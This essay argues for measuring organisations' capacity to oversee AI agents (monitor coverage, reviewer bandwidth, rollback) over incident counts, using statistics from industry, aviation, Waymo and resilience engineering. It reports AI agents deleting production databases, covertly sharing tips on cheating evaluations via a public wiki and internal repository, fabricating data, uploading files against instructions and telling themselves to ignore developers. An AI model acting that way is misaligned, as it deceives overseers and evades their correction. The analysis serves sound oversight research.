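# Measuring the capacity to oversee AI systems instead of counting incidents

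## What incidents, oversight and oversight capacity are

Oversight of an AI system means understanding what the system does and correcting it when it goes wrong. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, whether or not anyone uses it. Both have become practical concerns because organisations now hand work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop of planning a step, acting through tools such as a code editor or a database connection, and observing the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents acting too fast and at too large a scale for their human overseers to keep up.

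An organisation that wants to show it runs AI agents safely can count how often something went wrong, or it can measure how well it would notice, stop and undo a harmful action. Counting is more familiar. Measuring the ability to respond requires more terms, several of which already have other meanings in neighbouring fields.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident is a recorded event in which somebody noticed that an AI system had caused harm or broken a rule set for it. Reid and colleagues mention the well-known case of a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live production database. A near miss is an action that would have done damage if somebody had not caught or undone it. Some events fit both definitions, such as when an agent breaks a rule but someone stops it before it does damage, so anyone who keeps a count has to decide where to put them. A harmful action that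 nobody notices is not counted, which is the main reason a low count can mislead.

Other bodies define incidents differently. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it caused actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an "AI hazard", which includes near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public repository, collects cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm.

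These choices affect the totals. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), human editors at the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news reports in many languages, reached 435 in January 2026 alone. Totals also depend on when editors process reports. Atherton (2026), writing for the AI Incident Database, reports that it gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, some from older reporting that editors had only then worked through.

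### Capacity, achievement, demand and the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the terms most carefully. It proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI companies let AI systems do their research, and with what effects. The paper defines oversight as the extent to which an actor understands the research process and exercises informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. The paper is about AI research, but its terms also apply to any organisation that runs agents.

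Oversight capacity, for them, covers both the expertise needed to understand the work and the resources needed to control it, such as staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much control people in fact exercise. Oversight demand is how much the work needs, given how much the AI does, how often it errs and what is at stake. The quantity they care about in the end is the oversight gap:

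oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity only limits how much oversight an organisation can achieve, and it does not appear in that subtraction. Chan and colleagues warn that an organisation may have the capacity for oversight but not carry it out, because of cost or negligence. For example, a company could own an excellent monitoring tool but have nobody reading its alerts.

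There is some evidence that people don't use all the oversight capacity they have. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned jointly with it, watched it work, and reviewed the result afterwards. Although they could read code well, they settled for what the researchers call "efficient, not perfect, oversight". One of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, so the interviews show that this happens but are little help in estimating how often.

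Demand for oversight can also change while capacity stays the same. If an organisation doubles its number of agents but keeps the same reviewers, the gap between demand and capacity widens, even though the reviewers are no less diligent. More reliable agents would narrow the gap. Some changes could either narrow or widen it. Chan and colleagues note that automation could free researchers' time for oversight, but that researchers might spend that time on faster development instead, which would raise demand.

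No one can yet measure the gap directly. People disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile, so Chan and colleagues track changes in demand rather than its absolute level. Capacity is easier to measure for a single organisation, because it can be broken down into testable abilities.

### Outcome, activity and capacity measures

Outcome measures, such as the number of incidents in a quarter, count what went wrong. Activity measures, such as the number of reviewers or their hours of training, count what overseers do or what the organisation spends on them. Capacity measures record how well the safeguards perform when tested. The simplest example is the share of seeded tests that reviewers catch. A seeded test is a known harmful example that someone places in the review stream to see whether it gets through.

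The same division exists for chemical plants. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) illustrates it with alarms. A plant can report the proportion of alarm tests that staff carried out on schedule (activity), the proportion of alarms that failed when staff tested them (capacity), or the number of alarms that failed in real use (outcome). The first measure doesn't determine the second, since a plant may test every alarm on time and find that many do not work. Hopkins is especially wary of activity measures once pay depends on them. A manager can in good conscience raise the number of people trained by shortening the course, whereas understating a failure rate takes some dishonesty.

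Several of Chan and colleagues' metrics fit the division into capacity, activity and outcome measures. For a capacity measure, they propose staging experiments in which an AI system is instructed to sabotage research, and reporting the percentage of its subversive actions that the company's oversight catches. Researcher headcount and the time researchers spend on oversight are activity measures, and the number of real attempts at subversion is an outcome measure. Their table groups metrics by what they give information about, so it lists headcount as evidence about capacity. That is fair up to a point, since more people can review more work, but headcount doesn't show whether those people catch anything.

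An experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, shows how far activity and performance can diverge. They had 36 people complete short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch, and 71 of these yielded usable results. Here is how far the participants got:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
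|---|---|
| Checked the code in some way beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. An activity measure would score this group at 92%, the share of tasks with some extra checking, while the capacity measure gives 39%. Asking the participants would not have helped much either, because they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect and gave a rating.

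The 39% catch rate depends on both the reviewers and the defects planted, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. It also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. The tasks were short laboratory exercises, quite different from work on a large codebase.

A seeded test can also fail to separate capacity from oversight achieved. Chan and colleagues note that their staged sabotage experiment, because it is controlled, does not quite measure the oversight that takes place in ordinary work. For test cases drawn from past activity, Reid and colleagues suggest having people judge the cases with enough time and resources, then comparing their judgments with what overseers catch under the load of normal operation. The shortfall indicates what the oversight system is missing in practice.

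### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers have an older, partly similar distinction between leading and lagging indicators. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a leading indicator as a routine check that essential safety activities are happening as intended. A lagging indicator comes from investigating events, including near misses, in which a safeguard failed. The guide advises plants to set one of each for every important control, which it calls "dual assurance", because organisations that monitor only failure data learn of a weakness after something has gone wrong.

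People use "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. Hopkins found that neither the HSE guide nor the Baker report, from the inquiry that followed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, kept to one meaning. An alarm that fails during a routine test is a leading indicator by the HSE guide's formal definition, but one of the guide's examples of a lagging indicator counts alarms that fail "either in use or during testing". A missed seeded test could likewise be called either, so neither label makes clear what it measures. Chan and colleagues use "lagging" in a further sense, applying it to many of their metrics because they record automation that has already occurred. "Outcome", "activity" and "capacity" are safer labels.

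Hopkins regards the rate of failures in real use as the best indicator, ahead of measures of capacity, where failures are frequent enough to yield a meaningful rate. He would turn to tests and activities only where failures are too rare to count. This is a serious argument for counting incidents, but it assumes that failures in use are noticed, which is less reasonable to expect of a silent defect in code than of a refinery fire.

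### The five steps of containment

Containing a harmful action means catching it and reversing it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that an evaluation of oversight should cover detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental workload and recovery, and that having an approval button proves little by itself. Containment has five sequential steps, and four capacities affect them.

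| Step | What has to happen | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | The action falls within what a monitor or a person can see | Monitor coverage |
| Flagged | A monitor marks the action as suspicious | Monitor coverage, together with the detection rate |
| Confirmed | A person examines the flag and judges the action harmful | Reviewer bandwidth |
| Acted on in time | Someone with authority decides what to do before the damage is done or spreads | Escalation latency |
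| Undone | Staff or software return the system to an earlier state | Rollback speed |

A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads records of an AI system's actions and flags suspicious ones. Coverage is the share of actions that a monitor or a person can see. The detection rate, called recall in technical papers, is the share of harmful actions within coverage that the monitor flags. Reviewer bandwidth is how much material people can examine properly. Review load, the reviewer hours needed divided by the hours available, is one measure of the strain on that bandwidth. Escalation latency is the time from the harmful action to a decision by someone with authority to act on it. Rollback means returning a system, its data or a model version to an earlier state.

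Suppose an agent deletes a production database. If it ran the command through a channel that nobody logs, oversight fails at that point. If the command is logged, a monitor has to flag it, and a reviewer has to reach the flag in the queue and recognise that the deletion was not routine clean-up. Someone must then be able to respond. Reid and colleagues warn of set-ups in which people can approve an agent's actions but have no power to stop the agent or reverse what it did. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether overseers are able to act, which depends on their authority, skill, willingness and grasp of the situation, from whether a workable intervention exists at that moment. For example, the engineer on duty may have all the permissions needed to restore the database but no recent backup to restore it from.

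Some actions cannot be undone, such as a payment that the recipient has already spent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may fail where agents take consequential and irreversible actions. For these actions, "in time" has to mean before the agent carries them out, so the organisation needs to hold them for approval. The order of the steps can also vary, since software may pause an agent as soon as a monitor raises a flag and a person may confirm the flag afterwards.

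The containment probability is the chance that a harmful action passes through all five steps. It is the product of the chances at each step, so a low chance at any one step makes the containment probability low.

### A running example

In an invented example, an organisation runs coding agents that together take 100,000 actions a day, such as editing files, running commands and querying databases. Ten of these actions are harmful. The organisation's monitors see 95% of all actions and flag 0.2% of those they see.

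The monitors flag 0.2% of all the actions they check, including harmless ones. This is not the detection rate, because a monitor could flag 0.2% of actions every day without flagging a single harmful one. We know that there are 10 harmful actions only because the example specifies it. A real organisation would know only about the harmful actions that somebody had noticed, and would base its incident count on those. We also cannot tell from these figures how many of the 10 the monitors flag, how many hours the reviewers have, how long a decision takes, or how much of the damage the organisation can reverse.

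## What a count of incidents can and cannot show

An organisation whose AI agents caused two incidents last year may conclude that the agents are safe. That conclusion needs four other things to be true:

1. People noticed most of the agents' harmful actions.
2. They recorded what they noticed, and kept to one definition of an incident.
3. The agents did enough work for a low number to reflect more than luck.
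4. The agents will keep working in conditions like those in which they earned the record.

Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how organisations cope with surprises, have broader objections to counting failures. But even without those objections, inferring safety from a low number of incidents has problems, and other industries have decades of data on those problems.

### Noticing harmful actions

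The number of incidents depends on how much harm the agents do and on how much of it anybody notices. If people record everything they notice, then:

incidents = harmful actions × share noticed

Some invented figures show how badly this can distort a comparison.

| Organisation | Harmful actions | Share noticed | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| B | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| A, after buying better monitoring | 100 | 50% | 50 |

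B's agents do a fifth as much harm as A's, yet B records nearly twice as many incidents, so a customer comparing incident counts would choose A. The last row shows an arguably worse problem. A's count rises fivefold when it improves its oversight, even though its agents behave exactly as before, so a manager could lower the count by cutting the monitoring budget.

Nobody can estimate the number of harmful actions from an incident count without knowing what share of those actions was noticed. If A ran seeded tests and caught about 10% of the planted examples, it could divide its 10 incidents by 0.1 and estimate that its agents had taken about 100 harmful actions. The estimate would be rough, particularly if the planted examples were easier to spot than real ones. It would also depend on the catch rate, which is itself a measure of oversight capacity, so A could not use its incident count to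 replace such a measure.

The organisation in the running example has 10 harmful actions a day among 100,000. If each has a 10% chance of being noticed, the organisation will record one incident a day on average. On about 35% of days (0.9 to the power of 10) it will record none.

### Recording what people notice

Even counts of workplace injuries are unreliable, though injuries are much harder to miss than a bad database query and employers have counted them for decades under a standard legal definition. David Michaels, then head of the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, told a safety conference that he "frankly doesn't believe" the national injury rates compiled from employers' records, according to the trade magazine ISHN. He blamed incentive programmes, which reward people for low numbers.

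Michaels also pointed out that on the day after the Texas City refinery explosion, BP's fatality rate was still zero. The workers who died were contractors, so BP's rate did not include them. An AI developer could likewise report a low figure without lying, by leaving out harm done by agents that its customers run.

Misclassification has the same effect on a smaller scale. American employers have to record an injury that needs medical treatment beyond first aid, so the choice of how to treat a cut can determine whether it is counted. SHP's *Safety Metrics*, an article for safety professionals, names misclassified severity and under-reporting as the main biases in injury rates, and advises against using the rates to set managers' incentives.

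### How much a clean record rules out

Even when people notice and record every incident, a clean record can mean very little if it is short.

Let an agent run n sessions without an incident, and let p be the chance that any one session produces one. If sessions are independent and p is the same for each, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible, set that chance to 5%:

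(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So:

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no incidents, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the true incident rate, because if the rate were higher, a record with no incidents would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

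After 1,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the rate of harmful sessions is 0.3%. If the organisation then moves to 100,000 sessions a day, that rate would mean 300 harmful sessions a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the trial was too short to rule out 300.

A busy deployment can lower this bound quickly. To bring it down to one harmful session a day, the organisation needs 300,000 clean sessions, which take three days. In general, showing that something happens less than once in a given period takes about three such periods without it happening. This is feasible for daily mishaps but not for disasters. An organisation that could tolerate one catastrophic action a decade would need thirty years without one to show that it met the standard, and it will have replaced its agents many times by then.

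The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. If people notice only a share d of harmful sessions, the chance of a clean record becomes (1 − dp)ⁿ and the bound rises to 3/(dn). With d at 10%, the same 1,000 clean sessions are compatible with 3,000 harmful sessions a day. The rule assumes that sessions are independent as well. A thousand runs of one agent on nearly identical tasks provide much less evidence than a thousand varied ones, because repeating those tasks won't reveal a weakness that they don't test.

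### Injury rates are mostly noise

A handful of incidents is not much more informative than none. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR, which is the number American companies most often use to judge safety. It counts recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Clients use it to choose contractors, and companies use it to evaluate managers.

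The researchers first worked out how precise the rate is. In one of their examples, a company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours reports a rate of 1.4, and a company with 24 injuries in 6 million hours reports 0.8. The difference could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and from 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place.

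They then tested the rate on 15 years of monthly records from ten companies in construction and related industries. They fitted statistical models to each company's history and checked how well the models predicted its later injury rates. By their estimate, 96% to 98% of the variation was random. Past rates predicted later ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. They also found no association between a company's injury rate and deaths among its workers, which casts doubt on the idea that cutting minor injuries will prevent fatal ones.

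I would not lean on every part of this study equally.

 

The paper gives the total exposure as 3.26 trillion worker-hours. That would take about 109 million full-time workers over 15 years, so the figure must be wrong, but the confidence intervals do not depend on it. The finding about deaths is harder to interpret because, if injury rates are nearly all noise, a real link between injuries and deaths would be difficult to detect in the records of ten companies. The SHP article cites American mining research that used a very large dataset and found that injury counts did predict later deaths. Both results could be right if the link is real but too weak for a single company to use.

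### Airlines with more incidents were not more dangerous

Airlines offer a different test because they record many kinds of events less serious than a fatal crash. If those events indicated danger, passengers on airlines that had more of them should also have been more likely to die. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang checked this in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000).

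One study of major US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996 measured danger as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die on it. The study compared that chance with the rate of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures.

| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
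| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

These correlations are all negative, and more strongly so for more serious events, whereas a useful warning sign would have a positive correlation. There were too few major airlines and fatal crashes to conclude that incidents make an airline safer, but the data give no support to ranking airlines by their incidents. Incident counts also failed to track risk over time. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled for major US airlines, while passengers' risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level. Barnett and Wang still thought that safety staff should study every non-fatal event, because each one may teach them how to prevent the next.

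Counting only fatal crashes avoids the problem of relevance but leaves too few events. On domestic flights from 1987 to 1996, USAir passengers faced about five times the risk of passengers on the other big national carriers. Barnett and Wang calculated an 11% chance of a gap this large even if all the airlines were equally safe. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'.

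The rule of three gives a similar answer for the airline with the best record, American Airlines, which flew 7.2 million domestic flights in that decade without a passenger death. The upper bound on its rate of fatal accidents is one in 2.4 million flights. The big carriers together had 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights, or about one in 3 million, so American's record was compatible with an average accident rate. Single years are even less informative. In 2017, only eight of more than four billion passengers died in air accidents, but Barnett (2020), in *Aviation Safety*, warned against reading too much into that figure because death tolls vary widely from year to year.

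### Deepwater Horizon

A count can also be accurate but track the wrong events. On April 20, 2010, executives from BP and the drilling contractor Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. According to NASA's *February Is For Remembrance*, the visit was partly to recognize the crew for seven years without a lost-time injury. The well blew out that night, and 11 people died.

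The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) distinguishes personal safety, which concerns common accidents that usually hurt one person (slips, falls and dropped objects), from process safety, which concerns rare releases of dangerous materials or energy that can kill many. The two have different causes and need different safeguards, so a crew can wear harnesses consistently while the well beneath them is unsafe.

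In its 2009 safety figures for the Gulf of Mexico, BP reported no deaths and no major incidents, but it gave no figures for overdue inspections and tests or for completed assessments of major accident risk. It counted leaks but had no measure of well kicks, which are unplanned flows of gas or fluid into a well, although several rigs working for BP had experienced them. The Board's examples of process safety indicators include how long a crew takes to respond to a kick, which is a measure of capacity that a crew can collect without waiting for a blowout.

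Outsiders who gave safety awards made the same mistake. They gave BP and Transocean 15 awards over several years, judging mainly on personal safety, according to Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012). The Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before a 2010 explosion there killed seven workers.

The Board investigates disasters, so its list leaves out every plant that had few injuries and never exploded. Its cases cannot show whether a low injury rate makes a disaster more or less likely on average. They do show that a plant can have an excellent injury rate while seriously neglecting the risk of a disaster. Similarly, an organisation that mostly counts small rule violations by its agents, such as edits to the wrong folder, could have a low count while neglecting the risk of a major security breach.

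### Where counting works

The best current case for counting incidents comes from driverless taxis. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, publishes its crash record alongside an estimate of how human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
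|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury figures imply about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Hopkins's preference for counting failures applies when they are this frequent.

The comparison also accounts for crashes that go unnoticed or unrecorded. People involved in an injury crash have reasons to report it, and federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes. Human drivers still under-report, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of their injury crashes are never reported to the police. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

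Outsiders have also studied the safety of Waymo's cars, which is useful because a company's analysis of its own safety deserves some suspicion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers.

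To make a fair comparison, the researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports and discarded events that were not really crashes. They judged that only 22% of the 736 remaining public-road crashes, across all companies, were serious enough for a typical driver to report. Comparing the raw count with police statistics would have made driverless cars look several times more dangerous than they were. The researchers could not calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors, because those companies do not publish their mileage.

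Even Waymo has not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths to be statistically meaningful, so it does not publish one. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below one per 100 million. With one death, it would need about 470 million miles.

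The record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, where its cars had driven relatively little. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California took the cars off its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The injury figures for city streets had little bearing on how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane, and the freeway incidents do not undermine those figures.

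Counting incidents worked for Waymo because its cars drove many miles, people outside the company could see and report the harm, and there was a human drivers' crash record to compare it with. The count stopped being a good guide when the conditions changed.

### What AI agents lack

AI agents probably do enough work to meet the first of those requirements, but the public rarely knows how much they do. For example, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, describes a model that deleted files and whole databases without users' consent. The entry draws on a news article, and an AI system wrote the explanation of why the case qualifies as an incident. This single entry covers losses by users around the world, and a reader cannot calculate a rate from it without knowing how many sessions the model ran.

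Incident databases are good evidence that a particular kind of failure can happen, but they don't reliably show how often it does. The AI Incident Database's annual count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If people's use of AI grew by more than that, incidents per use fell. The count could also have risen because journalists became more interested in AI failures, even if the failures themselves didn't change.

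Outside witnesses are even rarer. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually another driver, but the traces of an agent's misbehaviour are often in logs that only its operator can read. In one exception, which came to light in September 2026, OpenAI's agents had used a German programming wiki for about two months as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the company's evaluations, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts and rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

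OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. OpenAI said the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the company had regarded the case as closer to a research finding than a security incident. The way a company classifies a case can therefore be enough to keep it out of the public count. If the agents had picked a private server, outsiders would have had no edit history to find.

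On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment, meaning cases where a model does not follow human intentions, together with six new reports (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, models used an internal software repository as a message board across training runs that were supposed to be separate. In another, a model searched public code for exposed access keys, then made up earnings data when it could not find what the user had asked for. In a third, agents uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services despite instructions to use only local files.

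A chart of OpenAI's public incidents would show a jump that month because OpenAI began reporting them then. The earliest of the six cases dated from the previous October. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the behaviour as observed in the last six months, which may mean that staff discovered some of it long after it happened. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, attributed the incidents partly to models improving faster than expected and partly to security controls that had not been good enough to catch such cases. If Chen is right, the earlier count was lower partly because oversight was weak.

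Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | Time to public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed deadline |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. The framework should improve how incidents are recorded, but it does less to help people notice them, since the process begins only once an employee has spotted something. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* joked that a reporting standard would mean more meltdowns to read about, and published incidents should indeed be expected to rise. A rival that published nothing over the same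 period might have better-behaved models, weaker monitoring or less willingness to disclose problems. No American law requires companies to disclose such cases, so a customer has little way to find out which explanation is right.

It is also unclear what to count as one incident. One of OpenAI's six reports describes a model whose working summaries included instructions it had written to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. The wiki episode involved thousands of posts over two months. Each case could be counted as one incident or many, and that choice would change the total more than most real improvements in safety would.

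Incident counts also mostly lack a human baseline. Police forces record crashes by human drivers, but there is no comparable public record of how often human engineers delete production databases or upload confidential files to the wrong place. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a given number of deletions by agents is alarming or ordinary.

AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model can change both how much harm occurs and how much of it overseers notice. Nolan reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about potential misbehaviour. If an organisation switched to Astra and its incident count fell by half, the new model might be behaving better, or overseers might be missing more of its misbehaviour.

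## How resilience engineering measures the ability to cope

Resilience engineers would find even a complete and accurate count of incidents insufficient, because a year without incidents may mean that an organisation copes well with trouble or that it had little trouble to cope with. *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (Hollnagel, 2010) defines resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that necessary work continues.

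Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's founders, holds that resilience is something an organisation does rather than has. A hospital may own a spare generator, but it copes with a power cut only if staff notice the failure, start the generator and look after patients in the meantime. In *RAG*, a book epilogue on his assessment method, he concludes that counting accidents or incidents cannot measure resilience. An accident is an outcome, and the same way of working can lead to different outcomes depending on what the organisation happens to face.

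*A capacity index to replace flawed incident-based metrics for worker safety* (Dekker and Tooma, 2022) reaches a similar position, partly by pointing out that a low injury rate does not protect a company from legal liability.

### The four potentials

Hollnagel does not try to measure resilience directly. He assesses four abilities that he thinks make it possible, which he later renamed "potentials".

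| Potential | What the organisation needs to do | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Act on disturbances and opportunities in time | How fast can it respond, and how long can it keep responding? |
| Monitor | Notice changes that could soon affect its work | How does it know that its indicators are valid? |
| Learn | Draw the right lessons from experience and change what it does | Does it learn continuously, or only after something has happened? |
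| Anticipate | Consider threats and opportunities beyond current operations | How far ahead does it look? |

If nobody behaves differently after an accident, Hollnagel thinks the organisation has probably learned nothing, however many reports it has filed. Accidents are also too rare to provide much practice, so he wants organisations to study ordinary work that goes well.

In a chapter also titled *RAG* in his later book *Safety-II in Practice*, Hollnagel warns that an organisation will not always use its potentials when it needs them. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish oversight capacity from oversight achieved.

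### From questions to a chart

Hollnagel's tool for assessing the potentials is the Resilience Assessment Grid, a set of questions about each potential. The general version has 64 questions on 39 topics, but he does not intend anyone to use it unchanged. In *How to Measure and Manage Systemic Potentials*, Hollnagel (2020) says the questions should suit the organisation, concern its real problems and have answers it can act on.

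Chuang, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of resilience potential*, show how much work this takes. The researchers, who included Hollnagel, adapted the grid for hospital emergency departments in Taiwan:

1. They translated the questions, compared them with three hospitals' policies and wrote a first set of 42.
2. Three emergency physicians rated each question for relevance, importance and clarity. Their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. After the researchers revised the set, it rose to 0.92.
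3. The researchers tried the questions in interviews, including one with four senior staff from a hospital's emergency department. They dropped two questions about delays in learning because the group could not settle what "delay" meant.
4. They finished with 38 questions on 32 topics, which take about two hours to answer.

Assessors then rate the answers. In Hollnagel's 2010 version, they use six grades, from "excellent" to "missing", to rate how the organisation typically works instead of how it performed in recent accidents. Chuang and colleagues could not agree on what "excellent" would look like, so they used four numbered levels and described the behaviour that earned each one. On checking the resources for an emergency plan, for example, a department gets 4 if it does so periodically, 3 if it occasionally consults experts, 2 if it changes them only after something has happened, and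 1 if it never does. These descriptions improve on grades like "excellent" because they give assessors who disagree a specific behaviour to argue about.

Assessors then draw a radar chart for each potential, with one spoke per topic. They mark each rating as a distance from the centre and join the marks to form a polygon. A dent in the polygon shows a weakness. Another chart has one spoke for each of the four potentials. The organisation repeats the exercise later to see how the shapes have changed.

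### Why Hollnagel rejects a single score

The right balance between the potentials depends on the organisation. In Hollnagel's example, responding well matters more to a fire brigade than thinking about the distant future, whereas a sales organisation may need both equally. A single score would hide where the problems are. It would also require fixed weights for the four potentials, and Hollnagel sees no basis for choosing those weights.

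Organisations are also hard to rank because each one has adapted the questions to its own work. Two hospitals that both score 60% may have answered different questions. Chuang and colleagues write that the grid was never meant to rate a unit or compare several. They call an overall score "a dangerous illusion" that chief executives may like because it makes the world look simple.

The same paper nevertheless calculates an overall score. The hospital that tested the questions scored 62% for responding, 34% for monitoring, 86% for learning and 56% for anticipating. Its overall score was 33%, lower than all four.

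This happened because the researchers scored the area of the polygon. With n spokes and ratings r₁ to rₙ out of 4, the score is:

score = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙr₁) / 16n

A department that gets 2 out of 4 on every topic therefore scores 25%, not 50%. The score also depends on which topics are next to each other, so the researchers warn users to keep the order fixed. For example, their seven monitoring ratings give 45% in the order the paper lists them, but the paper reports 34%, which the same ratings would give in a different order.

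Multiplication is reasonable for the containment probability, because a harmful action has to pass through every step before anyone can contain it. Neighbouring spokes on a chart have no such relationship. Hollnagel's objection is therefore strong against a general resilience score, but weaker against a single number used to answer a narrow question about a defined sequence of events.

### Woods on running out of capacity

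David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and another founder of the field, starts with the demands on a system. According to *Measuring Resilience Potentials* (2020), he distinguishes four meanings of resilience: recovering from a shock, withstanding one, stretching when events exceed what the system was built for, and staying adaptable over the long term. He calls the ability to stretch "graceful extensibility".

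In Woods's account, every team has some spare capacity to adapt, which shrinks as demands rise. When it runs out, the team is saturated and can't keep up with new events. A brittle team fails suddenly at that point, while a team with graceful extensibility notices its spare capacity shrinking and finds more before it runs out.

Suppose six engineers are on call and each can deal with one outage at a time. On a normal day they face two outages at once, so four engineers are free. The company grows, and five simultaneous outages become normal. The engineers still handle every outage, so the count of unattended outages stays at zero, but their margin has fallen from four free engineers to one. Then eight outages arrive together. Two go unattended if nobody else can help, but the team may cope with all eight if it called in colleagues when it reached five.

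Woods's account suggests measuring three things here: how many engineers are free at the busiest times, how early the team notices that it is running short, and how much help it can add before the work overwhelms it. Work records can supply the first, but the other two probably require a drill, because a team that has never come close to being overwhelmed has no record of how it behaves when it is. With Hollnagel's grid, the engineers would rate their own readiness instead. Woods's approach is closer to measuring oversight capacity, and it applies directly to reviewers whose queue of flagged actions grows faster than they can clear it.

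Anderson, Ross and colleagues, in *Defining adaptive capacity in healthcare*, describe hospital work in similar terms. Capacity regularly fails to match demand, for example when staff are ill or equipment breaks, and people adapt to close the gap. They caution that engineering ideas about load may be useful metaphors without describing how people behave, and that adaptation can also do harm. A nurse who skips a check to see more patients has adapted, and so has a reviewer who approves flagged actions without reading them. A measure of margin should therefore count only work that people do properly.

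### Three applications of the grid

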